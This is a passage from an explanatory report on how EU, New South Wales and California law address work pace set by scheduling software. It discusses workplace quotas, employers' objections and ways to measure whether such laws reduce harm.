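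Aloisi and De Stefano point out that the Act leaves out software that does not meet its definition of AI. The formula that raised the gearbox worker's target from 150 to 180 units is one line of arithmetic, so the Act probably would not cover it. Data protection law applies to simple software too, but it governs how employers use personal data, and Aloisi and De Stefano note that a system can comply with it and still set unreasonable targets.

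### What may change in the EU

On 6 October 2026, the European Parliament voted by 413 to 210, with 29 abstentions, to ask the European Commission for EU rules on psychosocial risks at work. Parliament can't draft EU laws itself, so the vote creates no duties for employers. The Commission has three months to respond.

The adopted text calls for stronger obligations on employers and for recognition that psychosocial risks can cause occupational diseases. Williams Jimenez (2026) explains in *Parliament Has Spoken* that members softened the text before the vote by asking for an impact assessment before any proposal and removing a legal presumption that certain health problems are due to work. Without that presumption, a worker has to prove that work caused their burnout, rather than the employer having to show that it had another cause. Proving this is difficult when the evidence on exhaustion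 comes mostly from averages across many people.

The Commission may give its answer in the Quality Jobs Act, which it had not published by 30 November 2026. That day, Aloisi and De Stefano reported that Roxana Mînzatu, one of the Commission's executive vice-presidents, hoped to see the act adopted in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management. The adopted text would still be a proposal that Parliament and the member states could amend or reject.

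Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to cover all workplace software, whether or not it counts as AI. Employers would have to assess a system's risks to health and autonomy before introducing it and during its use, and suspend it if it was harmful. They would also remain responsible for software they bought from a supplier. As described earlier, an employer may rent scheduling software without knowing how it sets targets. Being liable for those targets would give the employer a reason to ask the supplier about them before signing the contract.

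### A safety duty and a quota law

Workplace safety law in New South Wales covers software. A business there must ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that the way a digital system allocates work does not put workers' health and safety at risk. It must consider whether the system leads to excessive workloads, unreasonable performance measures or excessive surveillance. The definition of a digital work system includes ordinary software and automation, so it would cover the one-line target formula. The law also provides for union officials to inspect a system when they suspect a breach, so someone other than the employer could find out how a target rises.

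California's warehouse quota law, in force since 2022, requires large warehouse employers to tell workers in writing which quotas they have to meet and what happens if they fall short. Workers can ask for records of their own speed. Employers may not enforce a quota that prevents workers from taking their breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules.

The law protects particular pauses without limiting how hard people work between them. Suppose a picker has to collect 100 items an hour and can comfortably collect one every 34 seconds, which would take just under 57 minutes. If they spend 6 minutes going to the toilet, they can collect only 95 items in the remaining 54 minutes, so they have a good argument that the quota is illegal. But if they can manage an item every 32 seconds, they can collect 101 in that time, and the quota is probably lawful even though they have almost no other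 rest.

| Law | Would it cover the picker? | What it requires on pace |
|---|---|---|
| EU framework directive | yes | a general duty to prevent risks, with no figure |
| Platform Work Directive | only if the picker works through a platform | no undue pressure from automated systems |
| AI Act | only if the software counts as high-risk AI | risk management and human oversight |
| New South Wales law | yes | no risk to health from the way software allocates work, as far as reasonably practicable |
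| California law | yes, at a large employer | no quota that prevents breaks, toilet use or safe working |

California's rule is the easiest to check, because a worker needs only a copy of the quota and a watch. In 2024 the state's labour commissioner fined Amazon nearly $6 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon contested the fine and said it has no fixed quotas. If an employer's targets depend on how a whole site performs each week, the employer and the regulator can disagree about whether a quota exists.

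### Employers' objections

European employers' organisations opposed the Parliament's request. According to Williams Jimenez, they argued in a joint statement that action plans and reporting duties would raise firms' costs, and that there was not enough evidence these measures would improve workers' mental health. The organisations preferred to rely on existing safety law, with better enforcement, guidance and talks between employers and unions.

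To limit costs for small firms, Williams Jimenez proposes lighter paperwork, simple assessment tools and advice before penalties, but no exemption. A rule's cost depends mainly on what employers must measure. A factory that already logs every cycle can report slack for almost nothing. A small firm that had to survey its staff about stress, protect their anonymity and write an action plan would face a real expense, and it would learn little from ten answers.

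The complaint about overlap is also fair, since one scheduling program could require a data protection assessment, an AI Act assessment and a workplace risk assessment. A program could pass all three and still exhaust people if none of them has to examine the pace of work. A single assessment that includes pace would solve both problems, while adding a fourth assessment for pace would leave the overlap in place.

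Employers also want flexibility, and CEPS partly agrees with them. It warns that too much regulation could hold back software that would improve jobs, for instance by matching tasks to people's skills. It still wants developers and employers to test systems for their effects on autonomy and predictability. Williams Jimenez would make employers assess workload, working time, autonomy and the clarity of people's roles, and act on what they find. This duty would let employers choose between a slower cycle and a longer break, but it is harder to enforce than a fixed limit. In Amazon's case in Washington state, for example, regulators could not prove that the pace of work was hazardous.

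The employers' argument that current law is sufficient is weaker. Williams Jimenez cites two reviews organised by the Commission in which some member states considered general safety duties inadequate for psychosocial risks. The reviews also found that legislation needs enforcement, as the employers argue.

### Do such laws reduce harm?

The reviews record what governments think of their laws but don't measure whether workers' health improved. The closest evidence is the comparison of Eastern and Western Europe described earlier, which can't separate the effect of labour laws from the effects of differences in industry and pay. Norway is a partial counterexample. It has strong job protection, yet sick leave rose there after manufacturers bought robots, although it might have risen more without that protection.

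The newest laws will take time to show results. The delays over the Platform Work Directive could help researchers, because they can compare riders in countries that adopted it on time with riders in countries that were late. Suppose the share of exhausted riders falls from 40% to 33% in the early countries and from 40% to 38% in the late ones:

effect = (33 − 40) − (38 − 40) = −5 percentage points

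The Norwegian robot study used the same method. Here, though, the group has only three countries, so one court ruling or one platform's departure could distort the result. Riders who lost their work because a platform left would also drop out of the survey unless the researchers followed them.

Researchers could also run a test in California by comparing injuries at its warehouses with those in states that had no quota law, before and after 2022. They would need to account for the pandemic and for other states that passed similar laws soon afterwards. They would also need data on the quotas themselves, since injuries could fall for other reasons while the pace stayed the same.
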